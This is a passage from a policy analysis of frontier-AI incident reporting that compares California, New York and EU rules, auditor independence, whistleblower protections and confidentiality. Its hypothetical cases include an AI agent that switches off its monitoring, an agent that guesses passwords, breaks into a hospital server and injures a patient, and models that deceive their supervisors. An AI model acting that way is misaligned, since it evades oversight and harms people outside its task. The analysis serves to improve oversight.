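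The lawsuit may produce a fuller record than any voluntary report. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could reveal more about what happened. A judge could also order better monitoring. If the parties settle before trial, the public may see much less of that evidence.

### Immunity for people who report

American aviation regulators protect people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who sends a report to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that she broke a rule. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the report as evidence against the pilot.

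Airlines have a separate arrangement that is closer to an AI developer's position. The FAA forgoes a civil penalty if the airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. Because the airline loses this protection if the FAA finds the violation first, it has a reason to look for violations as well as report them.

The large number of aviation reports is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the pilots' candour comes from immunity. Pilots also have a strong professional interest in avoiding crashes, and no experiment has compared similar pilots with and without the protection. Immunity may be less effective at persuading developers to report candidly, since official penalties are only a small part of what they fear.

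Similar terms could cover the hypothetical agent that stopped its monitoring in April 2026, if the company promptly reported the incident and fixed the cause. They would not cover the hospital break-in, because a patient was hurt and a company should not be able to cancel a victim's claim by reporting the incident.

### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor can check a developer's account, but only if the auditor has no reason to please the developer. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

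Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different way of hiring, paying and checking auditors in a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories. The 240 factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while independent staff repeated some of the pollution measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate results.

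Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. More honest reporting led the factories to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because managers expected the regulator to act on the reports.

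The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two honest experts can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe. The trial is therefore more relevant to factual claims, such as whether a safeguard was on or how many monitoring alerts staff had read.

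METR's reviews of developers' risk reports avoid part of the problem because METR, by its own account, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. But developers still decide whether to invite METR and what to show it, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. A reviewer that depends on an invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it isn't paid.

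Anthropic's draft federal bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine a company and its frontier models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

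The ban on result-based payment would not be enough if companies could choose their evaluators. In Gujarat, the hope of being hired again was enough incentive for an auditor to file a clean report, even without a bonus. The department could assign evaluators from its register and collect the fees itself. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's, so it might replace broader reporting with a duty to warn only about the most extreme dangers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act.

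From 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will make auditors, rather than the developer, responsible for recording deviations. The state could make the audits more reliable by assigning the auditors and having a second team recheck a random sample of their findings. For example, the second team could select 50 monitoring flags and use the logs to confirm when someone opened each one.

An annual visit may still miss a departure that lasts only five days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. There is a precedent in nuclear regulation, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each operating plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the plant's staff. AI evaluators would need similar protection,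 as well as permission to inspect records without asking the team that made them. The AI arrangements are too new to judge whether evaluators will have either.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Suppose 20 people know about an incident and each has a 5% chance of revealing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reaching the 99% that the first disclosure example required would take 90 people. If the company told only five, the chance would fall to 23%. Whistleblowing can therefore raise the chance of discovery, but the prospect of it may encourage a company to keep bad news within a small group.

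SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Because the definition of a protected employee is narrow, an engineer who builds training tasks and happens to discover that someone has deleted records may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

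Employees who report misconduct can suffer for it even when the law protects them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where federal law often entitles a whistleblower to a share of the money recovered, but only 14% elsewhere. The reward is the most plausible explanation for the gap, though other differences between healthcare and other industries may also contribute. This suggests that protecting AI employees from dismissal would work better if they could also receive compensation.

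California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If a court found this to be true, the company's own incident reports would be less credible, because the employees best placed to correct them would have had reason to stay quiet.

### How to write a report that may become evidence

A report on the developer's own conduct should begin with facts that others can check and keep the company's interpretation separate. The National Transportation Safety Board does this when it investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Its factual reports may be used in lawsuits for damages, but the law excludes its conclusions about an accident's probable cause. This separation lets investigators discuss causes frankly without hiding what happened.

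For the hospital incident, part of the report could look like this. The times and counts are invented.

| Part | Entry | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The outside connection had been open since 11 February. On 1 March the agent tried 212 passwords, logged in at 14:10 and stopped four programs | An investigator from outside the agent's team, who cites the original logs |
| Interpretation | The open connection was the main cause | The incident panel |
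| Dissent | Two panel members think the main cause was training that rewarded the agent for finishing jobs quickly | The two members, in their own words |
| Missing evidence | The company had already deleted six hours of network records under its normal schedule | The person in charge of preserving records |

The dissent matters because the panel's majority has chosen the explanation with the easier fix. The company can close a connection in an afternoon, but it might have to retrain the model if the dissenters are right. A regulator who sees both views can ask for a test, such as giving the agent another slow job and another reachable server in a sealed network. If the agent tries to break in again, closing one connection was not enough.

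The people who write the report should not answer to the manager whose team ran the agent. They should also be able to obtain records without that manager's consent, since their independence is of little use if they see only selected logs. A senior manager may correct factual errors in the draft, but the final report should list any changes to its conclusions. The company's lawyers can advise on the draft in separate documents and mark anything they remove.

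As soon as the company suspects a serious incident, someone outside the team should copy the relevant records to storage that neither the team nor the agent can change. In the hospital case, that would have been 3 March, when the engineer saw the unexplained traffic. Waiting for the panel's conclusion on 12 March would have let routine deletion erase nine more days of records.

An outside investigator should handle some events from the start, such as an injury, a break-in at another organisation, or a case in which senior managers may be involved or there is evidence that somebody altered the records. The regulator should choose the investigator and set the scope, and the developer should pay through a fund that the regulator controls. Outside investigations would be too expensive for every near miss, so the internal team can handle an event such as a blocked attempt to switch off monitoring,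 provided an auditor sometimes checks a sample of such cases.

### The risk of discouraging candour

If regulators treat every honest report as an admission of wrongdoing, the developers that search hardest for incidents will be punished most, and developers will report less. They may route investigations through lawyers, read each definition as narrowly as possible and stop looking for incidents that nobody has noticed. Regulators would then know less about dangerous models than they did before they started enforcing the law.

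Experience in medicine suggests that disclosing mistakes need not bring the increase in lawsuits that companies fear. After the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010). The study compared one hospital system before and after the change, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may not have caused the whole reduction. Hospitals also deal with one patient at a time, whereas an AI incident can become international news.

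SB 53 already gives some protection to developers that report honestly. Its ban on false or misleading statements does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly names the wrong cause in its first report should therefore not violate the ban if it had reasonable grounds at the time. But the exception does not stop the state from using an accurate report to prove a different violation.

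Congress went further in a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Courts may not admit the reports as evidence, and governments may not base enforcement solely on information obtained through them. A victim or prosecutor can still use the original logs to prove what happened. Neither California's AI law nor New York's appears to offer the same protection.

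A similar rule would suit AI incidents if it protected only complete and timely reports. The hypothetical developer could then describe its agent's break-in frankly without the patient's lawyer being able to use the report as an admission. The patient could still use the network logs and the hospital's records to seek damages. If the developer had deleted those logs or left the guessed password out of its report, it would lose the protection and face a penalty for concealment.

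## What regulators and the public can do with the reports

In its report on the hypothetical break-in at the Belgian hospital, the developer tells Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York and the European AI Office that the agent guessed a password. Only the European AI Office has an express power to demand the network log that would confirm this.

Cal OES and DIGIT must review every incident report that a developer files, according to the texts published by Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate. Neither text requires either office to review the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so an office could legally leave a summary unread. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the offices may choose whether to review those reports.

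The state reporting provisions also don't require a developer to answer follow-up questions or let officials inspect its systems. New York comes slightly closer, because large developers must name a contact person to receive inquiries. DIGIT could add reporting duties by rule. For now, officials who doubt a report mostly have to rely on the state's Attorney General, who can investigate and issue subpoenas, as California's did with OpenAI.

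The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then request that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses.

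| After submission | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the underlying evidence | Attorney General, by subpoena | Attorney General, by subpoena; DIGIT could add reporting duties | Commission, by formal request |
| Test the model | No express power for Cal OES | No express power for DIGIT | Commission or its appointed experts |
| Share incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | National authorities, in confidence |
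| Share internal-use summaries | Not listed | Other governmental entities | No direct equivalent |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | No express power for Cal OES | No express power for DIGIT over a model's risks | Commission |

The EU's powers are clearest for models on the European market, and it is uncertain how far they extend to models that developers use only internally. The American summaries are about those internal models, and the offices that receive the summaries have the least power to check them.

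### Building the capacity to verify

Verification also requires people who can run the tests. New York has set up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. It can study public models without a developer's cooperation, but the RAISE Act gives it no right to test internal ones. Large developers must each pay a share of DIGIT's costs, which is a sound way to fund oversight because they don't choose who checks them.

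California may go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

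The most detailed study of how to carry out California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published eight days before the governor's recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before the law passed.

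Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect some early choices to shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information.

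Reports will be difficult to triage with the present form. An official who reads "an agent gained access to an outside server, and one person was injured" can't tell whether the cause was a single open connection or a tendency to guess passwords, which other copies of the model share. Cal OES could rank reports by whether the danger is continuing and whether other developers' systems could have the same fault, but the form has no questions about either.

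The study describes SB 53 more generously than the law's text warrants. It presents an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but the reporting provisions impose a duty to review and grant no power to inspect. California has so far left much of the verification to subpoenas and future legislation. One of the study's writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. That doesn't discredit the analysis, but all three organisations have a stake in how closely AI companies are checked.

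Employees give a regulator another way to check a report. California may share reports from protected employees along with incident reports. New York's law adds no whistleblower protections, probably because the state's existing ones may already apply, according to an earlier analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### What the public may see

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't get them through records requests. New York residents also can't sue a developer for violating the RAISE Act, because it creates no private right of action.

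New York's exemption may contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the quarterly summaries is in section 1422. A restatement of the Act by IRMI, an insurance publisher, has the same reference. Someone could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court might well reject this argument because the Act calls the submissions confidential. The general exemption for trade secrets could also protect parts of them. The legislature should still correct the section number before the first summaries arrive in April 2027.

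Anyone can request documents from the European Commission under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. The Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The AI Act separately requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

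California and New York let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If it removes the failure rate of its monitoring program from a transparency report, it could write, "We have removed a test result that would help an attacker avoid detection." Readers would know that a result exists, but not whether the failure rate is 1% or 40%.

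The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show the full text to the state, and the five-year rule doesn't cover the incident log or the test results behind a quarterly summary. A developer could keep every redacted sentence until 2032 but delete the evidence for a summary within months, unless a lawsuit or another law required it to keep that evidence. European authorities must delete data they collected under the AI Act once they no longer need it. This limits what a thief could steal, but it may also remove older records that would reveal a slow trend.

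### Annual summaries from a handful of companies

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, names the Legislature as the recipient and lists a due date every January until 2038. New York's reports, which begin a year later, must also include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends, and may include other information relevant to the safety of frontier models. Neither state requires its report to cover the internal-use summaries.

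Anonymity is hard to preserve with so few developers. Suppose only two companies file incident reports in 2027. The hypothetical developer files one about the hospital, and a rival files three about models that deceived their supervisors. Cal OES writes that it reviewed three incidents of deception and one loss of control that injured somebody.

- The developer subtracts its own incident and learns that its rival had three cases of deception.
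- The rival can do the same and learns about the injury.
- Anyone who has read about the hospital in a newspaper recognises the fourth incident.

Cal OES could prevent some of this, though not the subtraction, by publishing only the total number of incidents. But legislators would learn almost nothing about what to fix from a total such as "four incidents".

Trends are equally hard to read. A rise from four incidents one year to eight the next could be due to chance, even if the danger hasn't changed. If each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, there is a 19% chance that at least eight would fall in the second. For a rise from 40 to 80, the corresponding chance is about 0.02%. The amount of use also matters. If developers' agents carried out 10 million tasks in the first year and 40 million in the second, a rise from four incidents to eight would mean that the rate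 per task had halved.

A total of zero incidents would be the easiest to misread. California's first report could correctly record no critical safety incidents for 2026, because the known break-ins that year did not clearly meet the state's definition. Cal OES should print the definition beside the number and list the kinds of events it excludes. It could also describe technical failures without naming companies, and combine several years when the counts are small.

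### What medical-device summaries hid

American regulation of medical devices shows how summary reports can hide a large problem. Manufacturers normally send the FDA a separate report each time a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which let manufacturers apply to report well-known problems with particular devices in periodic spreadsheets instead of individually, with a line of codes for each event. Deaths still needed individual reports.

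Repeated reports of a familiar fault rarely teach investigators much, so the programme sensibly aimed to free staff to work on something new. But the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, so doctors and patients who searched the database could not see them.

In March 2019, Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports.

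The FDA had already started to replace the programme with one with public malfunction summaries, and it formally ended the old one in June 2019, after the press coverage. It then released about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. Many described malfunctions that hurt nobody, and a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault.

The FDA had the information throughout, so the failure was mainly that others couldn't see it. The condensed format made this worse because a code for "failed to fire" omits what the surgeon was doing and what happened next. A quarterly total of an AI agent's blocked attempts to switch off its monitoring could mislead in the same way. If the total rose from 150 to 450, readers would see the increase but not that the agent had started using stolen passwords. A regulator that accepts totals should therefore also ask for a few full examples, and require individual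 reports again when the rate or the method changes.

### Sharing reports and accepting federal ones

New York can send both kinds of report to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to its Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California lists incident reports, but not internal-use summaries, among the documents its agencies may share.

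*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel between states. New York is a natural place to start because DIGIT belongs to the state's financial regulator. State financial regulators are also used to working together. For example, several states can jointly examine a company through their shared State Examination System.

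A state without the staff to run its own programme could learn a great deal this way. The platform would make transmission secure, but some legal problems would remain. New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law, but not from the law of another state that holds a copy. DIGIT would need a written assurance of confidentiality before it sent anything. Cal OES is an emergency agency, so it may not have access to a financial regulators' platform, and California's law doesn't clearly allow it to send its own summaries in return. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that the reports will be stolen.

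Federal reporting could reduce the duplication, because both states may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. California doesn't require copies, so Cal OES could not be told about incidents it is supposed to summarise every year.

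The House bill on incident reporting sets a seven-day deadline. It is stricter than California's law on both timing and the range of incidents covered. In New York, DIGIT would have to decide whether the bill's wider range made up for a deadline longer than New York's 72 hours.

### Could one report serve several regulators?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with international approaches. If more states pass such laws, a developer could soon have to report the same incident to half a dozen authorities.

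A common incident report for the EU, California and New York looks feasible. The EU Code's initial report already includes the date and a description of what happened. It would contain everything on the two states' forms if it also gave the reasons the event qualifies under state law and said whether the event involved internal use. For the hospital incident, the developer could write one account by 9 March, the European deadline, and send it to the states once it had grounds to believe that the event qualified there. It would add a short legal annex for each authority's definition.

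Periodic reports are harder to combine because New York's summary covers internal use across the whole company, whereas a European Model Report covers one model. The developer could use the same risk register, ratings and test results for both, but would still have to write two documents.

A single report would also keep regulators from comparing different accounts of the same incident. If the developer told New York that its agent had "reached" a server and told the AI Office that it had guessed a password, officials who compared the two reports would know what to ask. With a common report, every regulator could receive the vaguer account. Political bargaining could also reduce the common form to the four fields that the states require now. The best arrangement is probably a shared factual report as detailed as the European one, with each regulator free to ask its own questions.

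### Confidentiality or publication

Security is the strongest argument for confidentiality. A full report on the coding agent would reveal where it found a password and how often the monitor misses an attack. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets, such as figures on internal computing. Companies may also write more frankly when they don't expect the press to quote them.

These reasons apply to some parts of a report more than others, and some of them weaken with time. An attacker gains little from knowing where the company's old files are once the company has removed the password from them. Publishing the number of tasks the agent performed, or the fact that a safeguard failed, is rarely dangerous.

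Publication lets people outside the government find mistakes. METR's published investigation corrected the motive OpenAI had given for the Hugging Face attack, and another developer could use such findings to check its own tests. Publication also lets the public scrutinize the regulator. If the summaries all stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Cal OES read them, asked good questions or did nothing.

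A reasonable compromise would be for the state to publish a short account of each critical safety incident 90 days after the report, covering what failed, who was harmed and whether the developer has fixed the cause. Logs, staff names and unrepaired weaknesses would stay confidential. The account should name the developer if its role is already public, because withholding the name would then protect very little. In other cases the state could withhold the name, though readers would sometimes guess it.

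DIGIT may be able to require the 90-day account without a new law, by using its power to add publication requirements. The New York State Senate text lists information after a critical safety incident as an example of what those requirements could cover. DIGIT could issue the regulation in 2027, well before its first annual report is due.
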